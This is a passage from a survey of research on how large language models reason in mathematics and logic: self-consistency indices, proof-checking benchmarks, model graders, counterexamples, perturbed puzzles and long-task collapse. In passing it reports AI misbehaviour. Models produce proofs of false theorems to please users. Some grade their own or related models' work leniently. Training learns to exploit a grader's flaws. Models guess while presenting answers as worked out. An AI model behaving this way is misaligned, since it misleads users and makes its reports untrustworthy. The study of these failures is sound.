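The researchers then tested nine leading models systematically. From every proof in which a model had made a logical error, they took one invalid step and asked the same model whether the conclusion followed. The models said no every time. Their average difficulty ratings for these questions were between 1.15 and 1.74, on a scale from 1 (trivial) to 5 (very hard). Because all the steps were invalid, a model that always said no would also have scored perfectly. But the models also gave suitable counterexamples, which they couldn't have done just by always saying no.

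The Epistemic Stability Index turns such contradictions into a score. It compares two sets of a model's judgments and counts how many in one set are incompatible with some judgment in the other. Here, one set contains the model's 300 proofs and the other its verdicts on the individual steps. A proof conflicts with the verdicts if the model rejects even one of its steps. If f is the fraction of proofs that conflict, the index is

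ESI = 1 − log(1 + γf) / log(1 + γ),

where Arkoudas and Batzoglou set γ to 5. The index is 1 if no proofs conflict and 0 if all of them do. Because of the logarithm, the first few conflicts lower it more than later ones.

GPT-5.2, for example, rejected a step in 58 of its 300 proofs, so f is 0.193 and 1 + 5f is 1.97. Dividing log 1.97 by log 6 gives 0.38, so the index is 0.62.

| Model | Proofs with a step the model rejects | Share of 300 proofs | Index |
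|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 54% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 160 | 53% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.1 | 122 | 41% | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 114 | 38% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 30% | 0.48 |
| Grok 4 | 82 | 27% | 0.52 |
| o3 | 79 | 26% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 | 20% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58 | 19% | 0.62 |

Arkoudas and Batzoglou misread the index as a probability. GPT-5.2's proofs conflict with the model's own verdicts 19% of the time, but they conclude from its score that a random proof has a nearly 40% chance of doing so. Five of the nine models score below 0.5, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 contradicted themselves in more than half of their proofs.

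However, the researchers asked only about invalid steps. A model might also reject a valid step in one of its correct proofs, which would be another conflict, so the true scores could be lower.

The index also depends on the length of the proofs, because one bad line makes a whole proof conflict. GPT-5.2 made a logical error in about 0.9% of its lines, and GPT-5 in about 4%. If GPT-5.2 judged every step correctly, an index calculated over steps instead of proofs would be about 0.97.

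Arkoudas and Batzoglou also calculate the index over incorrect proofs alone, which gives 0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.38 for GPT-5.2. They take a low value to mean that a model's mistakes are not settled beliefs. But both models rejected every invalid step they were asked about, so GPT-5.2's higher value doesn't show that it believed its mistakes more firmly. The formula implies that about 73% of Gemini's incorrect proofs and about 41% of GPT-5.2's contained a rejected step. The rest must have failed for other reasons, such as bad syntax or a missing proof.

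### Correct verdicts and correct explanations

Judging a single step is easier than finding the faulty step in a whole proof. ProofGrid's checking tasks test the harder skill and whether a model can justify its verdict.

The equational checking task has 200 proofs, about half of which contain one error. It has three levels of scoring. The first requires only a verdict on each proof, the second also requires an explanation of each correct proof, and the third adds a diagnosis of each incorrect one. Suppose a step is f(a) = g(a, b), justified by the equation f(X) = g(X, b). To explain it, the model must state which part of the expression changed, where that part was, what replaced it and which equation applied. If the step were f(a) = g(b, b) instead, the model would have to identify it as the first error and give both the expected result, g(a, b), and the actual one.

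ProofGrid's propositional tasks show how much scoring only a model's verdict on a proof can overstate its ability. In one of these tasks, 53 of the 300 proofs contain an error, and the table covers only those 53.

| Model | Says the proof is incorrect | Also finds the error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 91% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91% | 75% |
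| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 64% |
| o3 | 75% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 2% |
| Grok 3 | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 2% |

Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 look as good as Gemini 3.1 Pro in the first column because they called every proof incorrect, including the 247 correct ones.

Some explanations contradict the model's own verdict. GPT-4.1 rejected a correct proof, then went through the supposed errors one by one, found that none was an error, and concluded that the proof was correct. It couldn't go back and change its verdict, because the requested format puts the verdict before the explanation. Rambling like this is a warning sign, as DeepSeek-V3's descriptions of errors averaged 281 characters when it was right and 424 when it had rejected a correct proof.

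Stronger models can also apply a rule inconsistently from one proof to the next. One rule in ProofGrid lets a model infer q from "p or q" and a complement of p. The instructions define two statements as complements if either is the negation of the other, so B and "not B" are complements of each other. GPT-5.2 rejected a correct step on the grounds that "not B" was not the complement of "not not B". In another proof it accepted C as the complement of "not C", although the two pairs have the same form. A single correct rejection is therefore weak evidence that a model has a stable grasp of a rule.

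Models showed little sign of favouring their own proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly assessed 91% of its own proofs and 89% of o3's. o3 correctly assessed only 81% of its own, compared with 92% of Gemini's. It also seemed more likely to accept its own incorrect proofs, but there were too few of these to be sure.

Long proofs are much harder to check. Arkoudas and Batzoglou gave four models 50 proofs of 720 to 987 steps, with many nested assumptions. Nine of the proofs contained one error each. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the right verdict on 69%, GPT-5.2 on 66%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 52% and GPT-5.4 on 48%. Calling every proof correct would have scored 82%. GPT-5.4 got about 26 verdicts wrong. Only nine proofs contained an error, so it must have rejected at least 17 correct ones.

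### Model graders for proofs in ordinary language

A proof in ordinary language usually leaves some premises unstated, so a checker must decide whether a gap is acceptable. Mahdavi and colleagues tested whether the five models in their olympiad study could do this. They took problems that the models had solved incorrectly and found correct solutions on a competition mathematics forum. Each incorrect solution contained an obvious fallacy. The models first judged solutions one at a time. They were then given a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, told that exactly one was correct, and asked to choose it.

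| Model | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions accepted | Right choice from a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48% | 43% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 52% | 50% | 49% |
| o1 | 31% | 39% | 50% |
| o1-mini | 36% | 45% | 46% |
| o3-mini | 26% | 31% | 52% |

Guessing would give 50% in the last column, so only DeepSeek-R1 did noticeably better than chance. The three OpenAI models accepted incorrect solutions more often than correct ones. Style may partly explain this, because people wrote the correct solutions and models wrote the incorrect ones. Forum posts can be brief and skip routine steps, while models' solutions tend to look complete even when they aren't, so a judge that relied on appearance would get such pairs wrong.

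Graders in the USAMO study were unreliable even with more help. Petrov and colleagues gave o3-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 a marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a marked answer. Averaged over the 11 models tested, human markers gave a total of 4.6 out of 42, while o4-mini gave 9.4, Claude 17.5 and o3-mini 18.7. In the most extreme case, o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5, about 22 times the human total of 0.9.

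The ratio is so large only because the human mark was so low. The change in the ranking is more serious, because subtracting a constant can't correct it. o3-mini gave its highest total, 23.8, to QwQ, which received 1.2 from the human markers. It gave only 18.4 to the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, which the human markers ranked first. o4-mini came much closer to the human marks overall, but it favoured solutions by OpenAI models. For example, it gave o1-pro 12.8, when the human total was 1.2.

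Guo and colleagues had better results with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between its verdicts on whether proofs passed and human ones ranged from 0.72 for proofs by the January 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 to 0.91 for those by o4-mini. Gemini was a stronger model than most of the earlier graders, but the test was easier in some ways. Many of the problems were at school level, the comparison with human labels covered only pass-or-fail verdicts, and Gemini's instructions listed common errors and included the solver's chain of thought.

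The results are less encouraging for university mathematics. Gonzalez and colleagues found in QEDBench that human evaluators passed 67.7% of the proofs, while DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2%, GPT-5.2 Pro 74.1% and Llama 4 Maverick 90.2%. DeepSeek's total is close to the human one partly because its mistakes cancel out. It rejected 12.3% of the proofs that the humans had passed and accepted 39.6% of those they had failed. Out of 100 proofs, it would pass about 59 good ones and 13 flawed ones.

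GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest grader overall, accepted 38.0% of the flawed proofs, and Llama accepted 74.8%. At these rates, about one in six of the proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro accepts is flawed, compared with one in three before grading, so it is useful as a filter but its approval doesn't establish that a proof is sound.

The model graders were most generous in combinatorics, where Llama's average mark was 0.36 above the human average on a scale from 0 to 1, and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 above. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 gave marks about 0.15 lower than the humans did, perhaps because experts accept proofs that leave out standard steps. The solvers also did badly in combinatorics, and a grader that gives every proof a similar mark will be most generous where the proofs are worst. The high marks in combinatorics could therefore reflect a general failure to tell good proofs from bad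 ones.

Gonzalez and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter marking scheme, which penalised the use of advanced theorems without proof. The correlation with human marks hardly changed, from 0.69 to 0.67, so they conclude that more detailed instructions bring little benefit. But the human evaluators had used the original scheme. A grader that followed the stricter scheme perfectly would have agreed less with their marks, so this comparison can't show whether the instructions worked.

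### Asking models to check their own proofs

If models can reject their own bad steps, telling them to look for such steps might improve their proofs. Guo and colleagues tried this with a prompt that asked models to review their proof step by step. They also combined it with the prompt described earlier, which required models to prove non-trivial theorems.

| Model | No extra prompt | Step-by-step check | Combined prompt |
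|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 21.0% | 24.5% | 23.5% |
| Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro | 24.5% | 24.0% | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 37.0% | 36.0% | 37.5% |

o4-mini's best result, 24.5%, amounts to seven more correct proofs out of 200. Each model made only one attempt per problem, so chance could account for a difference of this size. Guo and colleagues also calculate what each model would have scored with the best prompt for each school level, which gives 27% for o4-mini and 42% for DeepSeek-R1. These figures are too optimistic, because choosing the best of several noisy results after seeing them raises the score even if the prompts do nothing.

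The small gains don't contradict the results on isolated steps, because the score rises only if a model both finds an error and replaces it with a correct argument. Many of the faulty proofs were also incomplete, and checking the existing steps doesn't supply the missing ones. To measure detection alone, researchers would have to count how often models withdrew a faulty proof or pointed to the faulty step.

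Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggest that low stability has one advantage, since a model's knowledge can still help it correct itself. A program could, for instance, send each step of a proof back to the model as a separate question. This should catch overgeneralisation fairly well, because "it holds for 1, 2 and 3, so it holds for every n" is a bad inference even out of context. It would not expose a circular argument, because the steps may all be valid.

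### Looking for counterexamples

A model that finds a pattern in a few cases should test it by looking for a counterexample beyond the kind of example it started with.

In propositional logic, this search is finite, because an inference with n different letters has only 2ⁿ combinations of true and false. Any combination that makes the premises true and the conclusion false is a counterexample. Isolated steps involve only a few letters, which helps explain why the nine models did so well on them. They could still go wrong on whole problems. For example, GPT-5.2 refused to prove one valid conclusion and offered a counterexample that it said satisfied every premise, although a valid conclusion cannot have a counterexample.

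In other areas of mathematics, there may be no finite list to search for a counterexample. To refute the claim that every continuous function has a derivative everywhere, a solver has to think of a continuous function that lacks one somewhere, such as |x|, which has a corner at 0. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2025) tested this skill with CounterMath in *One Example Shown, Many Concepts Known! Counterexample-Driven Conceptual Reasoning in Mathematical LLMs*. CounterMath contains 1,216 statements from university textbooks of counterexamples in algebra, topology, real analysis and functional analysis. The model has to decide whether each statement is true and give its reasoning.

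The researchers scored the verdicts by macro F1. F1 combines the share of the model's "true" answers that are right with the share of true statements it labels "true". Macro F1 averages this with the same figure for "false", so a model can't score well by always choosing the more common answer. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 60.1 out of 100, GPT-4o 59.0 and Qwen-max 58.9. Most of the open models scored around 30, while a program that always answered "true" would score above 33, because more than half of the statements are true.

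GPT-4o and o1-preview did about equally well on verdicts but not on examples. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge to compare the models' examples with those in the textbooks. The rate of full agreement was 39.8% for o1-preview and 19.7% for GPT-4o. These figures may be too low, because a valid counterexample can differ from the one in the textbook. They still suggest, as ProofGrid does, that a verdict alone is weak evidence of the reasoning behind it.

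Training on counterexamples helped only slightly on a test that requires them. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math on 1,025 proofs that used examples or counterexamples. Its F1 on that test rose from 38.3 to 39.7, about as much as it gained from a simple hint to give examples. Its accuracy rose much more on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 80.5% to 87.9%. MATH doesn't specifically require counterexamples, so better use of them may not explain that gain.

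All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and o1-preview's score is no guide to what later models can do.

### "Proofs" of false theorems

Every proof of a false statement contains an error, so asking models to prove false statements is a simple way to test whether they notice their own mistakes. A model that claims to have proved a false statement must have missed at least one error.

*BrokenMath* (2025) applies this idea to competition theorems. A language model altered each theorem to make it false but still plausible, and an expert checked the result. The best response is to disprove the false version and recover the original theorem, and the worst is to produce a convincing proof of the false version. The benchmark treats this as sycophancy, the tendency to accept what a user says without question. Several methods reduced it, but none eliminated it.

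*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) includes a similar test for research mathematics, BrokenArXiv. Its false statements originally came from altering results in the abstracts of recent papers, and a human reviewer checks each one. The model may use computational tools and is prompted only to attempt a proof. It gets 0 points if it claims to have proved the false statement. It gets 2 points if it doesn't recognise that the original statement is false but says that it couldn't prove it, that its proof is incomplete or that it changed the statement.

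This scoring separates honesty from detection. A model that reports that it is stuck doesn't mislead anyone, but it hasn't identified the statement as false.

A model may "prove" a false statement because it cannot tell that the statement is false, or because it follows the request even though it can tell. Researchers could distinguish these causes by asking the model in a separate conversation whether the statement is true. If the model says the statement is false, its behaviour resembles that of GPT-5.2, which rejected inferences it had written in its own proofs.

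### Training models to check proofs

The graders in QEDBench were general-purpose models. Training a model to grade can produce marks closer to those of human experts. Gonzalez and colleagues cite two systems for olympiad proofs, ProofBench and RefGrader, as evidence that fine-tuned graders and multi-step grading procedures can produce marks that correlate highly with those of human judges. In DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues use a trained grader to reward another model for its proofs.

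A grader whose marks correlate highly with human marks may still be too lenient for this purpose. If it gave every proof two marks too many, the correlation would be perfect, but it would still pass flawed proofs. Competition problems also come with detailed marking schemes, which university exercises and research problems often lack.

A grader's usefulness in training also depends on how many of the proofs it grades are correct. Suppose a model writes 16 proofs of a hard theorem, of which 4 are correct, and a grader makes mistakes at the same rates as GPT-5.2 Pro in QEDBench. On average, it would pass 3.7 of the correct proofs and 4.6 of the 12 flawed ones, so more than half of the rewards would go to flawed proofs. On an easier theorem with 12 correct proofs and 4 flawed ones, it would pass about 11 correct proofs and 1.5 flawed ones. Training with this grader could therefore work well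 on easy problems but poorly on the hard ones, where models most need to improve.

Training can make this worse, because models learn to exploit a grader's weaknesses. If the grader misses circular arguments in long proofs, for example, training will reinforce them.

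## Tests that vary a problem while keeping its logic

Asking a model to check proofs tests whether it recognises a broken rule. Researchers can also test whether it follows a rule, by changing parts of a problem that don't affect how the rule applies. Validity depends only on an argument's form, so a reasoner that relies on the form should do equally well if invented words replace the nouns. If a model does worse with the invented words, its success on the original must have depended partly on something other than the form.

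This inference holds only if the change does not make the problem harder in other ways. For example, new numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and a longer problem gives a model more chances to make a mistake. Most disputes over these tests are about such side effects.

### New numbers, irrelevant sentences and new names

The best-known test of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple released in 2024. They started from GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 school word problems that many models may have seen in training. They turned 100 problems into templates and made 50 new versions of each by changing the names and numbers. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and the researchers took this as a sign that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

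Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of these models, all open and with fewer than 30 billion parameters. The drop was statistically significant in only eight. The score on the originals comes from just 100 questions. On a set of that size, a model with an 80% chance of getting each question right will usually score between 72% and 88%, so a drop of three or four points may only mean that its score on the originals was high by chance. Having 5,000 new versions doesn't remove this uncertainty. But chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20, not eight, and a drop that isn't significant may still be real.

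The new versions also contained larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues measured the size of the numbers by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question. A question containing 12 and 500 scores about 3.8, and changing the 12 to 48 raises the score to about 4.4. Once they allowed for number size, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. In another, Microsoft's small phi-2, the drop disappeared when the model wrote a Python program to do the arithmetic. Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which the researchers found no better explanation than patterns learned from the training data.

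Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that accuracy fell when they added irrelevant clauses. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on stronger models in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They generated word problems about people who own and exchange apples, then mixed in 60 sentences about someone irrelevant to the question, such as that this person enjoys sharing food. The share of problems solved at least once in five attempts fell from 75% to 50% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 50% to 20% for Claude 3.7. OpenAI's o1 went from 50% to 45%, a difference of one problem if there were 20, the usual number in these tests. The extra sentences don't change the logic, but they make the relevant facts harder to find.

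Changing only the names in a formula comes closer to the ideal test. Malek and colleagues gave models a logical formula and asked them to pick its negation from four options. The names were single letters, words for describing films, or random strings of 20 characters. The table shows accuracy on the most deeply nested formulas, where guessing would give 25%.

| Model | Letters | Film words | Random strings |
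|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 75% | 80% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82% | 82% | 68% |
| Claude 3.7 | 80% | 82% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82% | 68% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 57% | 55% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45% | 35% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 23% | 38% |

Four of the seven models scored between 13 and 18 points lower with random strings than with letters, and the other three lost two points or none. The researchers' statement that all models did best with letters and worst with random strings therefore doesn't fully match their figures. Random strings also take more tokens to write. Models often shortened them to single letters in their working and then mixed them up, so some of the errors are copying mistakes rather than failures to understand negation.

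### Famous puzzles made trivial

A model that has memorised a puzzle may give the memorised answer even when the question changes. Malek and colleagues tested this with 97 well-known puzzles and "unpuzzles", versions of the same puzzles edited slightly to make the answer obvious.

One puzzle concerns an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. For all the chameleons to match, two of the counts must reach 0, so their difference must be 0. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4. None is a multiple of 3, so none can become 0, and the answer is no.

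The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Now the purple and yellow ones can simply pair off, and everything turns maroon.

Every model did worse on the unpuzzles. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 79% of the puzzles but only 18% of the unpuzzles. The strongest models' scores fell less, with o3 going from 88% to 74%.

These figures don't show whether the models failed because the unpuzzles resembled famous puzzles or because the models couldn't solve the easy problems at all. To find out, the researchers rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles in a new setting with the same logic. In one, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, who switch to the third team whenever fans of two different teams meet. This table covers those 64 problems.

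| Model | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Unpuzzle in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 41% | 50% |

All nine models did better in the new setting, which suggests that resemblance to a famous puzzle caused some of the errors. However, o3 got only about three more problems right. Two of the models, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, also wrote the first drafts of the new versions, and models may find wording written by a model easier to follow. No model got more than 80% right in the new setting, even though the answers are supposed to be obvious, so this resemblance can't be the only difficulty.

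The content of the wrong answers is better evidence of memorisation than the scores are, because difficulty alone would not lead a model to repeat the original puzzle's solution. Human annotators found material from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 solutions to unpuzzles. Of these, 22 were wrong and almost identical to the original puzzle's solution. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 34 and 20.

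A model that solves the original puzzle instead of the unpuzzle answers the wrong question, but its reasoning may still be valid for that question. o1 made a different mistake with the chameleons. It applied the remainder test to the new number, found that the test didn't rule out an all-maroon island, and concluded that one was possible. The conclusion is true, but o1 treated a necessary condition as sufficient. The test can only show that an outcome is impossible, and o1 didn't describe meetings that would turn every chameleon maroon.

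### A model whose training data are known

Outsiders don't know exactly what data commercial models were trained on, so they can't be sure which problems are new to a model. In 2025, Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University avoided this uncertainty by training a small model from scratch on data they had made themselves, as The Decoder describes in *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*. The tasks were simple operations on letters. One shifts each letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns APPLE into NCCYR. Another moves the last letter to the front, turning APPLE into EAPPL.

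Zhao and colleagues then changed one thing at a time. They trained the model on one operation and tested it on another, or trained it on four-letter words and tested it on words of three or five letters. It failed quickly in both cases. When the length changed, it added or removed letters to keep to the usual number of steps. Even a few meaningless tokens in front of the word disrupted its reasoning. The researchers concluded that language models are "sophisticated simulators of reasoning-like text".

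The experiment shows that a model can learn to write fluent steps without learning the general rule behind them, though it may have learned a different rule. On four-letter words, "move the last letter to the front" and "move the fourth letter to the front" always give the same result. On APPLE, the first gives EAPPL and the second gives LAPPE. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, just as two formulas fit the first five cases of the circle problem, so the data provide no evidence for the intended rule over the other.

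A large language model has seen words of every length, which would eliminate the second rule. Results from a small model with narrow training may therefore not carry over. Zhao and colleagues illustrated their point with a commercial system, a Gemini model that correctly worked out that 1776 was a leap year and then called it a normal year. When The Decoder's reporter tried the same question, GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro got it right and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't, though one question proves little either way. But every researcher interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* accepted that negative results, especially those from small open models, may not hold for the newest models.

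### Puzzles that grow one step at a time

In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the solver moves the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, and then moves the smaller ones onto it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Five disks take 31 moves and ten take 1,023, but the method is the same.

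*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the second Apple study, used this property to make problems longer without changing their logic. It included three other puzzles: swapping two rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and River Crossing. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't write long reasoning. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

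On the smallest puzzles, the models without long reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models. The reasoning models were ahead at medium sizes, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Telling them the algorithm made no difference.

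*The Illusion of Thinking* drew many objections. Lawsen (2025) collected several of them in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus. Malek and colleagues note that the reply began as a joke but think some of its points are legitimate.

One of those points is that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. The Apple researchers had included such cases and marked the models wrong for not solving them, but their revised paper leaves these cases out. This doesn't affect the main result for River Crossing, because most models already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

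Lawsen also argued that the models reached their output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution about 82,000, which is over the limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped all cases above 12 disks. But an 8-disk solution takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models cut their answers short, since one output included the line "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Shojaee and colleagues report that, with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. If so, Lawsen's suggestion can't explain most of the failures, because a model that was only abbreviating its answer would stop rather than make an illegal move.

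A third objection is that models know the method even when they can't write out every move. Lawsen asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and reports very high accuracy in a few trials. The Apple researchers reply that such programs probably appear in the training data, and that they wanted to know whether models could carry out the steps. Both sides can be right, since a model may be able to state a procedure and still not execute it reliably. Similarly, GPT-5.2 wrote inferences in its proofs that it rejected when asked about them separately.

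### Whether a sudden collapse needs a special explanation

A steep fall in accuracy looks as if the model has stopped reasoning, but small errors that build up can produce the same curve. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suppose that a model's attention to earlier tokens is always slightly off, and that it writes a wrong token once the accumulated error passes a threshold. From this they derive a formula for accuracy with two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. If q is 2, the formula simplifies to

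accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task. Suppose that r is 0.0001. A task of length 50 then has an accuracy of 98%, and doubling the length repeatedly gives 63%, 22% and 6%. Since each extra disk roughly doubles the length of a Tower of Hanoi solution, accuracy would fall from 98% to 22% with just two more disks, even though the method and the noise rate stayed the same.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well, deviated systematically in some cases and failed completely in one.

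Accumulated error is a less convincing explanation for some of Apple's other findings. Claude solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost every time but went wrong after about four moves of the 11-move River Crossing puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, it also made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, though it got past move 100 with 10. Shojaee and colleagues suggest, without testing the idea, that models have seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. Lawsen suggests, also without a test, that the next move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to work out, whereas harder planning puzzles require a search.

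Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results were "wrong" and came from a quirk in how companies trained the models of the time, which are now obsolete. He says models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the problem, though he thinks it would be interesting to revisit the results. The article gives no data to support his account. He could be right about the shrinking effort, which may well depend on training, even if small errors still accumulate over very long solutions.

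### Grammars that no model has seen

The Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks, so models may have seen its solutions in training, and those solutions are long lists. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by giving models a newly generated grammar and a string of symbols and asking for a one-word answer on whether the grammar can produce the string.

Here is a small grammar of this kind:

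- S → X Y
- X → P Q
- Y → Q P
- P → a, Q → b

Starting from S, we replace each capital letter according to the rules until only small letters remain. S becomes X Y, then P Q Q P, then a b b a. The answer is therefore yes for a b b a and no for a b a b. In a larger grammar, a symbol may have many replacements, so the solver has to search. The standard method takes time proportional to the number of rules times the cube of the string's length, so a string twice as long takes about eight times as much work.

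The researchers generated 200 grammars, with up to about 500 rules that replace one symbol with two others, and strings of up to 50 symbols. They tested eight models in April and May 2025. With yes and no cases weighted equally, o3 was right 70% of the time, GPT-4.1-mini 63% and o4-mini 59%. The others scored between 48% and 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Most models did well on small grammars and short strings, but all of them fell to about chance on the largest grammars.

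Petty and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions often began with a sound method, trying to derive the string from the rules. As the strings got longer, the models switched to guesses based on irrelevant features such as the string's length. GPT-5 classified the responses, with some checks by people. The amount the models wrote peaked early, at roughly a tenth of the limit, and then fell. OpenAI doesn't publish the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but its length followed the same pattern, so the researchers infer that these models were also giving up and guessing. They call this "quiet quitting".

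That inference is reasonable, since a correct method needs more steps for longer strings. But some of the models applied the rule correctly to short strings, so this shows that they stopped using it on longer ones, not that they lacked it. They then answered yes or no as though they had worked the answer out.

Some models were also biased towards one of the two answers. GPT-4.1-nano, for example, answered yes for nearly all the longest strings. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tests seven open models on whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula, presenting each formula in six wordings. To deal with this kind of bias, it requires a model that answers yes to give an assignment that works, which a program checks.

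### The same puzzles with later models

Researchers have partly rerun the Apple puzzles on stronger models at least once. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) used nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and the checkers puzzle, at five or more levels of difficulty. They tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a Qwen model, and checked every solution with a program.

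GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of all the problems and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. Both did much better on River Crossing than the other models, which often failed from the second level on. This weakens the most striking of Apple's results, the failure on a puzzle with an 11-move solution. But only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, and no model solved the fifth level of a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs. Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 solved the easiest level of Sudoku, and no model solved a harder one.

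Utsho and colleagues argue that a model using a real algorithm should get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse points to pattern matching. They also note that if each step is correct with probability p, the chance of completing a solution of L steps is about p to the power L. Because L doubles with every added disk, this chance also falls steeply. They count an answer as a collapse if it is incomplete or the program can't parse it, so some collapses may be formatting failures.

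The Rubik's Cube results show how the wording of a task can change what it tests. Models did surprisingly well, and DeepSeek V3.2 solved even the sixth level. But the prompt lists the moves that scrambled the cube, so a model only has to undo them in reverse order, which takes no search and hardly any understanding of the cube.

None of the six models is GPT-5.5 or a successor, so this study can't confirm or refute Bubeck's statement. It supports the narrower conclusion that the collapse comes later in stronger models and no longer affects all the same puzzles. The RELIC results describe models from spring 2025, even though the paper came out in July 2026. The newest models tested on the unpuzzles were o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

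### Right answers from shortcuts

Doing well on these tests doesn't prove understanding either. Quanta Magazine reports a study from computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's research at the Santa Fe Institute, in which reasoning models did very well on visual puzzles resembling analogies, but partly by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'". In these puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of pictures, works out what changed from the first picture to the second, and makes the same change to a new one.

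Suppose the intended rule is "keep only the largest shape", and the largest shape in every example also happens to be red. The shortcut "keep only the red shape" then fits all the examples. If the largest shape in the test picture is red too, both rules give the right answer. Moving the shapes around or changing the background wouldn't show which rule a model is using, because the largest shape would still be red. The tester has to include a picture in which the largest shape isn't red.

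In every test in this section, a model's accuracy can stay the same either because the model uses the right principle or because it uses a shortcut that the changes happened not to affect.

### What a drop in accuracy can show

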